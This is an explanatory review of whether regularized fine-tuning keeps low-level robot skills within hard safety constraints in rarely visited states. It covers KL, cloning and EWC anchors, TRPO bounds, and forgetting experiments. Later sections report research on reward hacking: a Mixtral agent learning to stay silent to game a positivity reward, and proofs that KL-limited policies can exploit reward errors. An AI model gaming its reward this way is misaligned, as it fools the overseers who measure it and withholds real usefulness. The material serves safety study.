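# Testing whether low-level skills still satisfy hard constraints in worst-case states after regularized fine-tuning

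## Low-level skills, planners and the penalties that anchor them

Hierarchical reinforcement learning trains agents, many of them robots, that have two levels of control. A high-level policy, the planner, decides what to do next. Low-level controllers, or primitives, carry out single skills such as braking or grasping when the planner commands them. Some primitives have a safety limit they must never break, such as not letting a mobile robot run into things. Engineers who adapt such an agent to a new task may keep training both levels together, with a penalty that holds each primitive near its earlier behaviour. The penalty is averaged over many states, but the safety limit applies in each one, so a primitive can have a low penalty and still break the limit in some state.

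### States, actions, policies and return

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes the state of its environment, *s* (for a robot, typically positions, speeds and joint angles), and picks an action, *a*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that rates the step. The agent's policy is the rule by which it acts. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, write it as π(a|s), the probability of choosing action *a* in state *s*, and give the standard goal of training as the highest expected return:

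$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

The return is the sum of the rewards *r* over a run, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over the runs that the policy produces. J therefore depends heavily on states that the policy enters constantly and hardly at all on a state that it enters once in a million steps. A state's visitation frequency is the share of time steps that the policy spends in it.

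In the systems discussed below, the policy is a neural network with weights θ. The same weights determine its actions in every state, so training on one set of states can change its behaviour in others.

### The two-level agent

*Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) describes the general division of labour. The high-level policy takes the task and an observation and outputs a subtask, plan or goal, and the low-level policy picks actions given that output and the observation. *Skill-Critic* (Hao, Weaver and colleagues, 2024) writes the planner as π(z|s) and the low-level policy as π(a|s,z), where the planner's output *z* is the command. Its planner picks a new *z* only after a fixed number of steps, while the low-level policy picks an action at every step.

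Commands take different forms in different systems. In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026), the navigation agent's command is a subgoal, a nearby place for the low level to reach. In *REFINE-DP* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid robot's planner sends velocities for the body and poses for the hands. The humanoid in *HLO-AMP* (Sleiman, Hammoud and colleagues, 2026) takes a command of twelve numbers: the height, roll and pitch of the base, three numbers for its motion over the ground, and three coordinates for each hand. Skill-Critic's commands are points in a space that a network learned from recorded demonstrations, and they need not be interpretable to a person. In all four systems, the primitive's action depends jointly on the state and the command, so tests of a primitive have to vary both.

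Freezing a primitive is the simplest way to keep it safe during further training. Sleiman and colleagues freeze the low level, train only the planner, and clip each of the twelve numbers in the planner's command to its range in the low level's training data. A frozen primitive responds to a given state and command as before, so earlier tests of it stay valid. Clipping gives only limited protection because it treats each number separately. A body height and a hand position can each lie within range but form a combination that the data never contained.

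Freezing the low-level skills also limits what the agent can do. Hao and colleagues showed this in the racing simulator Gran Turismo Sport, where they gave their agents 40,000 demonstrations of deliberately slow driving. An agent that learned only to select among the resulting skills took 36.4 seconds to complete a course with one corner, and collided with the wall. Skill-Critic, which also tuned the skills, took 27.2 seconds, close to the 26.1 seconds of the game's rule-based driver. It also spent less time in contact with the walls, so tuning the low level can make an agent safer on average as well as faster.

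Gu and colleagues give a different reason for tuning both levels. As the planner learns, its commands drift away from those the controller trained on, and the controller follows them less accurately. Gu and colleagues therefore updated the two together, which gave a higher success rate and more accurate motion than tuning either alone. *QF3* (2026) reports similar evidence from robot-arm policies that have no separate planner. Two methods that left the pretrained weights unchanged and adjusted only the policy's input noise or its finished actions brought little improvement on long tasks.

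### Three anchors

Unrestrained fine-tuning of a pretrained policy often goes wrong. *ExT* (Zhai, Terenzi and colleagues, 2025), which trains a policy for excavators, describes instability and catastrophic forgetting, the abrupt loss of earlier abilities. An anchor is a penalty that counters this by keeping the tuned primitive, π_θ, close to the reference primitive, π_ref, which is the primitive before fine-tuning.

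Most anchors rely on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution over actions, *p*, lies from another, *q*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}\right]$$

The divergence is measured in nats when natural logarithms are used, and it is zero when the distributions are identical. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance *d* apart, it equals d²/2σ², so a shift of one standard deviation gives a divergence of half a nat. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) provides an empirical reason to penalize it. In both language models and robot models, the amount of forgetting tracked the KL divergence between the tuned and original policies, measured on the new task. This finding concerns a model's overall performance on earlier tasks, which is a coarser measure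 than its behaviour in a particular state.

**A KL penalty on the states that the current policy visits.** Training maximizes the return minus a weight α times

$$L_{\mathrm{KL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,z) \sim \pi_\theta}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|s,z) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|s,z)\big)\right]$$

The expectation E averages over the states and commands that the agent meets during fine-tuning, with its current planner and primitive. If the planner's behavior changes, so does the set of states where the penalty applies. Hao and colleagues use this form for Skill-Critic's low level and adjust the weight α automatically so that the average divergence settles at a chosen target. Zhai and colleagues keep the weight fixed at 0.02.

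Some versions of the penalty reverse the order of the two policies. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) puts the reference first, in a method called kickstarting. This penalty grows steeply when the tuned policy drops actions that the reference favours, whereas Skill-Critic's grows steeply when the tuned policy takes up actions that the reference almost never chose. The order does not affect which states count. Policies that generate actions by a flow, a gradual transformation of random noise, need a different distance measure, and *QF3* penalizes the squared difference between the tuned and the original flow.

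How closely to hold low-level skills to a reference policy has to be found by trial. In a maze task, Hao and colleagues found that a narrow reference distribution restricted the low-level policy too much, while a wide one let it forget its skills. Reward rose as they allowed a larger divergence. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), on robot navigation, calls the KL penalty common practice but replaces it with small update steps and partly frozen weights, and performance improved. Someone tuning only for reward therefore has a reason to let the skills move further from the reference.

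**Behaviour cloning on a stored buffer.** Behaviour cloning means training one policy to copy the actions of another. Before fine-tuning begins, the engineer collects a buffer *B* of states from the earlier training, together with the reference primitive's responses to them. The penalty is

$$L_{\mathrm{BC}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,z) \sim B}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|s,z) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot|s,z)\big)\right]$$

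This anchor still applies to the stored states even if the agent no longer goes near them. Which states it covers depends on the buffer, which held 10,000 samples in the robot-arm experiments of Wołczyk and colleagues. Zhai and colleagues use a similar method when they fine-tune on new demonstrations, mixing in a small number of old ones from other tasks.

**Elastic weight consolidation (EWC).** This method, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced, leaves the actions aside and penalizes changes to the weights:

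$$L_{\mathrm{EWC}}(\theta) = \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta_{\mathrm{ref},i}\right)^2$$

They compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value. The stiffness of the spring is F_i, the weight's Fisher information, and λ sets the strength of the whole. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, explains F_i as a measure of how much the network's output would change if that weight changed slightly. Applied to a primitive, his definition reads

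$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{(s,z) \sim D_{\mathrm{old}}}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(a|s,z)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]_{\theta=\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

where D_old is the data from the earlier training. The states enter only here, before fine-tuning starts. After that the springs are fixed, wherever the agent goes.

The unequal stiffness matters, because when Kirkpatrick and colleagues made all the springs equally stiff, the network kept much of the old task but could not properly learn the new one. In practice F_i is an estimate, sometimes from a small sample. van de Ven trained an image classifier on five tasks in succession. Its final accuracy over all five was 69.5% without EWC, 84.9% with the Fisher information averaged over all the old data, and 84.6% with only 500 of the old images. A few hundred examples are therefore nearly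 enough for average accuracy, but a rare input could easily be missing from such a sample.

None of the three formulas contains a term for the worst state.

### Hard constraints and cost budgets

Safe reinforcement learning, the field that trains agents under safety limits, mostly expresses those limits as averages too. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count among its most popular forms a budget on expected cumulative cost:

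$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le \xi$$

Here *c* is a cost for each unsafe step and ξ is the budget. This form is appealing partly because the cost has the same mathematical shape as the return, so an algorithm can combine the two in one objective with an adjustable weight. A budget is also the natural way to express some limits. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez give the example of an electric car whose total energy use must stay below what its battery holds.

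This framework fits collisions less well. Suppose that each step in collision costs 1, that there is no discounting, and that the budget is 0.01 per episode. An agent that spends one step in collision in one episode out of a hundred meets the budget exactly. Any agent that meets the budget has at most a 1% chance of a collision in an episode, because that probability cannot exceed the expected number of collision steps. Gorbov and colleagues work within this framework, and their two-level agent consistently met its budget, but a budget above zero leaves room for unsafe steps.

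A hard constraint must hold at every moment of every run. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) sets such limits apart from the much-studied bounds on expected cumulative cost. Wachi and colleagues write the step-by-step version as

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\left[c(s_t,a_t) \le \xi\right] = 1 \quad \text{for every step } t$$

Even this is not quite strong enough for a primitive, because the probability covers only the runs that a given policy produces from given starting conditions. If the current planner never brings the robot into some state, the primitive could fail there and the probability would still be 1, but a different planner may later bring the robot there. A limit on the primitive itself has to hold for every command the primitive might receive, at least from states where some controller could still avoid the violation.

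### A braking robot

In an invented example, a robot drives at speed *v* straight towards an obstacle at distance *x*, and its planner chooses the speed and when to brake. The hard constraint is that the robot must stop before it reaches the obstacle. The reference primitive brakes at 2 m/s². At a constant deceleration *b*, the stopping distance is v²/(2b), so from 2 m/s the robot needs 4/4 = 1.000 m to stop.

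Fine-tuning has changed the primitive in one respect. While *v* is above 1.5 m/s it now brakes at only 1.5 m/s², and from 1.5 m/s downwards it brakes at 2 m/s² as before. Stopping from 2 m/s therefore takes two stretches, one down to 1.5 m/s and one from there to rest:

$$\frac{2^2 - 1.5^2}{2 \times 1.5} + \frac{1.5^2}{2 \times 2} = 0.583 + 0.563 = 1.146 \text{ m}$$

The tuned primitive stops the robot just as the reference primitive does from speeds of 1.5 m/s or less. If the planner orders a stop from 2 m/s when the robot is 1.1 m from an obstacle, the reference primitive halts it 10 cm short, but the tuned primitive lets it hit the obstacle at about 0.43 m/s.

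During training, the planner almost never commanded high speed near obstacles. The tuned and reference primitives behave identically in slow approaches, so the difference between them rarely appeared. But nothing in the primitive prevents a planner from commanding 2 m/s close to a wall, so we need to know whether the constraint holds in every state where the robot has to satisfy it, whatever the planner commands.

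## Why a small average divergence can hide a violation

We can calculate in one line how much a primitive can change in one rare state while the KL penalty stays small. A similar calculation applies to a cloning buffer and to elastic weight consolidation.

### One rare state within the average

Let d(s) be the visitation frequency of state *s*, and D(s) the KL divergence between the tuned and the reference primitive in that state. To keep the formulas short, *s* here includes the planner's command, and where states are continuous it stands for a small region of similar ones. The KL anchor measures the sum of d(s)D(s) over all states. KL divergence is never negative, so if the sum is at most a budget δ, no single term can exceed δ:

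$$\sum_{s'} d(s')\,D(s') \le \delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad D(s) \le \frac{\delta}{d(s)}$$

The rarer the state, the weaker the limit. In a state that the agent never visits there is no limit at all.

For the braking robot, the dangerous state is a stop from 2 m/s with an obstacle 1.1 m ahead. Suppose that the robot spends one time step in 100,000 there, so that d(s) is 0.00001. Suppose also that the primitive has two options: firm braking, which stops the robot in time, and soft braking, which does not. The reference primitive brakes softly with probability e⁻¹⁰, about 0.000045, or once in 22,000 such stops. The tuned primitive always brakes softly. The divergence in this state is then

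$$D(s) = 1 \times \log\frac{1}{e^{-10}} = 10 \text{ nats}$$

and its contribution to the average is 0.00001 × 10 = 0.0001 nats. A budget of 0.01 is a hundred times larger, and would allow a divergence of 1,000 nats in this state. An engineer watching the average would notice nothing, although the primitive has gone from almost always stopping in time to never doing so.

Reversing the order of the two policies in the divergence, as kickstarting does, helps only if the tuned primitive never brakes firmly, which makes the reversed divergence infinite. If the primitive still brakes firmly once in 22,000 stops, the reversed divergence is again almost exactly 10 nats, and the average hides the violation just as well.

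With an average divergence budget of 0.01 nats, at most 0.01/10 = 0.1% of time steps can have a divergence of 10 nats or more. This limit is reassuring about overall performance, but the dangerous state takes up only 0.001% of steps, so a hundred equally rare states could all diverge by 10 nats within the budget.

### A maximum in the theory, an average in the algorithm

The figure of 0.01 comes from a standard algorithm. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, introduced a method, TRPO, that limits how far a policy may move in each update. The limit defines a trust region around the policy from before the update, whereas an anchor ties the primitive to one fixed reference, but both measure distance in the same way. Their theory gives a lower bound on the new policy's return:

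$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - C \max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot|s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here *L* estimates the new policy's return using the states that the old policy visits, and ε is the most any single action can gain or lose compared with the old policy's usual behaviour. The guarantee depends on the maximum divergence over states, so a change of 10 nats in one rare state weakens it as much as a change of 10 nats everywhere.

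Training by this formula would be extremely slow. With a discount factor of 0.99, *C* is 39,600 times ε, so a divergence of 0.01 nats subtracts 396ε from the bound. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (Li, Tsu and colleagues, 2026) proved that without discounting, the trust region contains only the old policy, so no update is allowed. Schulman and colleagues replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on the divergence. Because a limit on the maximum constrains every state separately, they also replaced the maximum with an average over the states that the old policy visits, which they called a "heuristic approximation". They set the limit to 0.01 in all their experiments.

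They also tested the substitution, but could run the version with the maximum only on cart-pole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a cart. That version learned somewhat more slowly, and they concluded that the two constraints have a similar effect. The comparison is weak evidence about rare states in a large network, because it measured total reward and used a linear policy with six parameters, which can change little in one state without also changing in others.

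For total reward the average has a sound theoretical basis. Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, proved a bound on the loss of return that uses the average divergence instead of the maximum. He also bounded the change in the states that the agent visits:

$$\sum_s |d_{\text{new}}(s) - d_{\text{old}}(s)| \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{old}}}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(s)\big]$$

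D_TV is the total variation distance, half the summed absolute differences between the action probabilities. Neither bound restricts the primitive's behaviour in a particular state. At TRPO's usual settings, the second bound also doesn't limit how much state visitation can change. An average KL divergence of 0.01 allows an average total variation distance of up to 0.071. With γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is then 14, but the left-hand side can never exceed 2.

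Researchers still commonly replace the maximum divergence over states with an average. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization*, train language models, for which a state is a prompt. They give the bound with the maximum over prompts, then use an average over the current batch "for tractability". Researchers who work on safety constraints also use averages. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, aim for policies that never incur any cost, yet their trust region limits the average divergence. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), which presents a method for constraints that apply in each state, reports better and more stable convergence with averages over states than with maxima.

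Some methods limit the divergence in each state. *Differentiable Trust Region Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds a final layer to the policy network. If the network's action distribution is too far from the old policy's, the layer replaces it with the nearest distribution within the limit. *Deep Black-Box Reinforcement Learning with Movement Primitives* (2022) uses such a layer for robot movements, and *TROLL* (2025) applies the idea to each token that a language model produces. If the reference primitive is fixed, an engineer could keep the layer after training, and the limit would then hold even in states the policy never visited during training.

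Even a divergence limit in every state only restricts how far the policy can move from the reference. It doesn't account for which actions are dangerous. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) shows that, under a fixed KL budget, the highest probability a rare action can reach shrinks only in proportion to 1/log(1/p), where *p* is its probability under the reference. For the braking robot, a limit of 0.01 nats in the dangerous state would let the probability of soft braking rise from 0.000045 to about 0.003, nearly seventy times its old value. That is far below 1, but a hard constraint does not allow it.

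### Cloning buffers and Fisher information

If the engineer fills a cloning buffer with 10,000 samples at random from earlier training, and the dangerous state had the same frequency there, the chance that the buffer misses it is

$$(1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$$

It would take about 300,000 samples to have a 95% chance of including the state at least once. These figures assume independent samples, but robots tend to stay in similar states for several steps at a time, so a buffer of complete runs holds fewer separate encounters and is more likely to miss the state. Even if the buffer contains the state once, the state's weight is only 1/10,000, so a divergence of 10 nats there adds 0.001 to the penalty. An engineer who has found the dangerous states can add them to the buffer and increase their weight.

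Elastic weight consolidation penalizes the squared change in each weight in proportion to the weight's Fisher information, which averages squared gradients over the earlier training states. Rarely visited states therefore have little effect on the penalty. If a weight affects behaviour only in the dangerous state, which makes up 0.00001 of those training states, its Fisher information is 100,000 times smaller than that of a weight with the same squared gradient in every state. It can therefore move about 316 times as far for the same penalty. If the engineer estimates the Fisher information from 10,000 sampled states, there is a 90% chance that the sample misses the dangerous state, in which case the penalty doesn't restrict the weight at all.

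Confident predictions can further weaken the penalties on changing weights. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) showed that in image classifiers the gradients almost vanish when the network is nearly certain of the correct answer, so the method underestimates the importance of the weights behind its most reliable predictions. The same happens when a policy chooses between two ways of braking. If the reference policy brakes softly with probability 0.000045, the average squared gradient is only about 0.000045 times the square of the weight's effect on the log-odds. Multiplying by the visitation frequency leaves a factor of less than one in two billion. Liu and Chang reverse the sign of the network's raw outputs when computing the Fisher information, which improved results on several tasks but does not change how often a rare state enters the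 average. For a policy that draws a braking force from a normal distribution, a narrower distribution strengthens the penalties instead.

### The exact optimum does not depend on visitation

The δ/d(s) bound gives the largest change that a budget allows, but training may have no reason to make that change. The visitation frequency scales down the penalty in a rare state, but it scales down the reward at stake there by the same factor. Let Q(s,a) be the expected return after taking action *a* in state *s*, net of later penalties, and let α be the weight of the anchor. For given values of Q, training maximizes

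$$\sum_s d(s)\left[\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a) - \alpha D(s)\right]$$

If the policy can choose its action probabilities in each state separately, it can maximize each bracket on its own, and the factor d(s) makes no difference to the result:

$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\,\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)}{Z(s)}$$

Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Jia and colleagues derive this form separately for each prompt. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives it for a language model's choice between problem-solving strategies and calculates how large a reward advantage one option needs to dominate.

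By that calculation, soft braking would have to earn 10α more reward than firm braking to reach a probability of one half, and 14.6α more to reach 99%. If collisions reduce reward, soft braking earns less in the dangerous state, so the optimal policy uses it even less often than the reference does. An exact optimizer with a sensible reward would therefore not produce the failure in the example, no matter how rare the state is.

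A second defence of KL penalties concerns actions that the reference policy never takes. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that an outcome that is impossible under the reference policy stays impossible under any policy with a finite KL divergence from it. A finite average divergence gives the same guarantee in every state the agent visits, because an infinite divergence in one state makes the average infinite even if the agent visits that state with probability 0.00001.

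### Shared weights, finite data and Gaussian actions

A neural network uses the same weights in every state, so it cannot maximize each bracket separately. Suppose a change to the weights makes the robot slightly smoother in ordinary driving but also makes it brake softly in the dangerous state. With α at 0.02, the value Zhai and colleagues used for their excavator, the 10-nat divergence lowers the objective by 0.02 × 0.0001 = 0.000002 units of reward per step. If a collision reduces reward by 1 unit, collisions lower the objective by another 0.00001 per step. Training therefore favours the change if it gains more than 0.000012 per step in ordinary driving.

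Training on one batch also changes a network's outputs in states outside that batch. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured this in agents learning to play Atari games. In a typical agent, one update on 32 recorded transitions changed the preferred action in about 10% of states. They had asked more than fifty practitioners how many updates such a change would take, and the median guess was 1,000. Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states. The rate fell steeply when the researchers replaced the deep network with a linear function.

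These agents had no anchor, chose among discrete actions and often switched between options of nearly equal value, so the percentages do not carry over to a tuned primitive. But the mechanism does carry over, and *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes the same unintended changes in networks that output a policy directly. Shared weights can also protect a rare state if it resembles common ones in which the anchor holds the primitive in place. The average divergence does not show whether a fast approach to a wall resembles a slow one closely enough for this protection.

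Limited data cause a separate problem. A batch of 10,000 steps has a 90% chance of not containing the dangerous state, in which case the estimates of both the penalty and the reward at stake omit it. Even a method that limits the divergence in each state separately may cover only the states in its data, as in the sample-based version of TRPO that Li and colleagues analyse. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) studies policies computed from a fixed dataset with the exponential formula above. In its construction, an action that never appears in the data gets an estimated value of zero. If the true value of soft braking is strongly negative because it leads to a collision, an estimate of zero causes the formula to give it too much probability.

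The argument about impossible actions fails for most robot policies because they usually draw continuous actions from a normal (Gaussian) distribution, which gives some probability to every range of values. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) note in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that the KL divergence between two such distributions is always finite. Suppose the reference primitive brakes at 2 m/s² on average with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the tuned one at 1.5 m/s² with the same spread. The means are five standard deviations apart, so the divergence is 12.5 nats, but this adds only 0.000125 to the average divergence.

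If the standard deviation were 0.01, the same change would be 1,250 nats and push the average over a budget of 0.01. How much a dangerous change raises the divergence therefore depends on the reference policy's standard deviation in that state, which may be an accident of training. Rudner and colleagues found that when a network learns a policy by copying demonstrations, its standard deviation often falls almost to zero in states far from the demonstrations. The penalty becomes enormous in those states, but it pulls the new policy towards actions that the demonstrations don't support, and it can make training unstable.

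### What two proofs show about KL-regularized policies

Cohen and colleagues studied a weakness of KL budgets that remains even when the divergence isn't averaged over observations. Their reference policy is an imitator, a model that predicts what a trusted person would do. Their KL budget covers the agent's whole remaining lifetime and applies to the worst case over everything the agent might observe, so rare observations count as much as common ones.

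The weakness is that, in a new situation, a careful Bayesian imitator cannot rule out actions that the person it imitates would never take, so it gives the simple ones a small but real probability. Cohen and colleagues proved that when a simple event occurs for the first time, some policy can get arbitrarily close to the maximum expected reward while staying within a modest KL budget. The required budget depends on the lengths of the shortest programs that describe the reward function, the event and one further number, not directly on how much data the imitator has learned from. More data only makes simple, unprecedented events rarer, and does so extremely slowly.

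The proof pairs each hypothesis about the person with a variant that behaves identically until the event and then switches to pursuing reward. The variant's program is only slightly longer, and both hypotheses fit the data from before the event equally well, so the imitator assigns the variant only slightly less probability. When an agent makes the switch, its KL divergence from the imitator increases once and then barely grows.

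The theorem assumes Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction that no computer can carry out and no learned primitive comes close to. If the engineer trusts the reference primitive itself, anchoring to it involves no imitator. But if the reference learned by copying a safe controller or a human operator, the tuned primitive can be close to the reference without being close to the original. Suppose the operator never brakes softly, but the reference and the tuned primitive both do so one time in a thousand. The tuned primitive's divergence from the reference is then zero, while its divergence from the operator is infinite.

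An experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, supports part of the argument. The agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum. With a KL budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing either. It used much of the budget at the start, after which staying silent added little divergence. With 10 nats, it did the same less consistently. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data, the share that corresponds to 10 nats. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, preferred the original model to the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of comparisons.

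Longer conversations with the same total divergence budget had a lower average divergence per token, but empty replies stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. Behaviour can therefore change lastingly even when the average divergence per step is low, which also matters for robots that run for many steps. Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it and asks for help when these probabilities add up to too little. They proved that this solves the problem in theory, but no practical version exists yet.

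In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined whether a small KL divergence from a reference policy keeps a policy from exploiting errors in its reward. They modeled the measured reward as true usefulness plus an error. If the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. When the heavy tail comes from the error alone, the policy can do this while being no more useful than the reference.

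Their construction makes extreme outcomes slightly more likely. Suppose that the reference policy gets a reward above *t* with probability t⁻³, and that a new policy raises this probability to 1/t:

| Threshold *t* | New probability of exceeding it | Gain in average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | about 1.5 | 0.013 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | about 1.5 | 0.000027 |

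The gain stays the same while the divergence shrinks towards zero, because the policy makes larger and larger changes to rarer and rarer outcomes. The braking example works the same way, since it involves a large change in a state that carries little weight in the average.

The theorem for policies assumes that each action has only one possible outcome and that the return depends only on the final state. These assumptions suit a language model, whose actions add words to a text, better than a robot exposed to disturbances. The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, weakening the penalty instead makes usefulness grow without limit. The reward models they tested appeared light-tailed, and bounding the reward removes the problem. A robot with a capped reward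 is therefore safe from this failure, but a small average divergence can still hide a violation in a rare state.

### When the planner changes

How often the robot reaches a state depends on the planner as well as the primitive. In the example, the tuned primitive causes a collision whenever the dangerous state comes up, which is once in 100,000 steps, or about once in 2.8 hours at ten steps per second. If a new planner drives faster near obstacles and brings the robot into this state 1,000 times as often, the same primitive, with unchanged weights, causes a collision every ten seconds. Under the new planner, the reference primitive would brake too softly about once in 2.2 million steps, or once in 61 hours.

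If the outcome in each state stays the same and the new planner visits no state more than *k* times as often as the old one, the violation rate can rise at most *k*-fold. But *k* is a maximum over states, and no finite *k* exists if the new planner reaches a state that the old one never did. Joint fine-tuning makes such shifts likely because the planner adapts its commands while the primitives change.

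If training continues with the new planner, a KL penalty on the agent's current states rises. The dangerous state now makes up 1% of steps, so its 10 nats add 0.1 to the average, ten times the budget of 0.01. The cloning buffer and the Fisher information date from before fine-tuning, so the new planner does not change their penalties. If the engineer installs the new planner after training has ended, no anchor is active, and the primitive keeps braking softly.

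## What fine-tuning experiments found in rarely visited states

Experiments confirm that fine-tuned policies can get worse in states they seldom visit, even when regularization keeps them close to a reference policy. A 2024 study measured the loss of skill in such states. Later studies measured the loss of safety, but only in agents with a single level of control.

### Near and far states

Wołczyk and colleagues examined what agents forget while they learn a new task. They divided the task's states into near states, which the agent reaches easily from the start and visits constantly, and far states, which it can reach only through the near ones. The agent therefore hardly sees the far states early in fine-tuning, and learning in the near states can meanwhile damage its behaviour in the far ones.

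They describe two situations in which this happens. In a state coverage gap, the pretrained policy is good in the far states but never learned the near ones. For example, a robot arm may be able to pick up an object but not open the drawer in front of it. In an imperfect cloning gap, the policy is a slightly flawed copy of an expert, and its small errors add up, so it seldom gets as far as the expert did.

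Their main experiments used two games and a simulated robot arm. In NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels, the pretrained policy had learned to copy AutoAscend, a rule-based bot, from 115 billion game steps. It scored about 5,200 points but rarely left the first level, an example of an imperfect cloning gap. The other two tasks had state coverage gaps. In Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game, the policy had been pretrained only from the seventh room onward but had to start from the first room during fine-tuning. The robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, remove a bolt from a wall, and then push an object around a wall. Its pretrained policy had mastered only the last two stages.

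Without an anchor, the policies lost much of their ability during fine-tuning. The NetHack score fell to 647, below the 776 of an agent trained from scratch. On the robot task, success at the last stage fell to zero within 100,000 training steps. Partial forgetting was enough to make the whole stage fail, since the network still assigned high probability to the correct actions in some of that stage's states.

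The best anchor depended on the task:

| Method | NetHack score | Montezuma's Revenge | Robot task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 647 | Lost much of its skill in the seventh room | No better than training from scratch |
| EWC | 3,976 | Kept the skill, but scored below cloning | Better than no anchor, worse than cloning |
| Cloning on stored states | 7,610 | Kept the skill and scored best | Completed all four stages in 80% of attempts |
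| KL on current states (kickstarting) | 10,588 | Failed | Failed |

Kickstarting failed on the last two tasks because it also pulls the policy towards the reference in the near states, where the reference had never learned what to do. In NetHack, the reference already played the first level reasonably well, so staying close to it there helped.

Kickstarting's high NetHack score hid a weakness at the Sokoban level, a puzzle in a deeper part of the dungeon. Solving the puzzle brings no immediate reward but unlocks equipment that matters later. Wołczyk and colleagues saved 200 games at the point where AutoAscend first entered the level, then had each tuned policy play on from there. The kickstarted policy had trouble retaining its Sokoban skill, while the cloning policy retained it. Kickstarting applies its penalty only in states from the agent's own games, which never reached Sokoban early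 in fine-tuning. The cloning buffer came from AutoAscend's games, which did reach it, so the policy kept training on how to solve the puzzle.

The comparison is flawed because the kickstarting penalty also faded during training, halving about every 35,000 updates, while the cloning penalty stayed constant. The fading may explain some of the lost skill. The ranking also depended on where the test started. In 1,000 ordinary games played from the beginning, the order reversed, with the kickstarted policy averaging 0.04 on the Sokoban measure and the cloning policy 0.00, probably because the cloning policy almost never reached Sokoban.

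A toy example with two parameters shows how learning in one place can damage a skill elsewhere. An agent walks right along a line to fetch an apple, then left to return home. The parameters are a weight, which multiplies an observation that has opposite signs on the two trips, and a bias, which pushes the agent in the same direction on both. If pretraining on the return trip stores "go left" mainly in the bias, learning to go right on the outward trip undoes that skill. The agent forgot more when the apple was farther away, because it took longer to reach the return trip and practise it again.

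How far forgetting spreads also depends on how much the network's observations differ between near and far states. Wołczyk and colleagues built a robot task whose near stages were copies of the far ones with a constant added to every observation. A constant of 0.01 caused no forgetting, 0.1 caused some, and 1 erased the skill. Common states therefore protected a rare one only when their observations were very similar.

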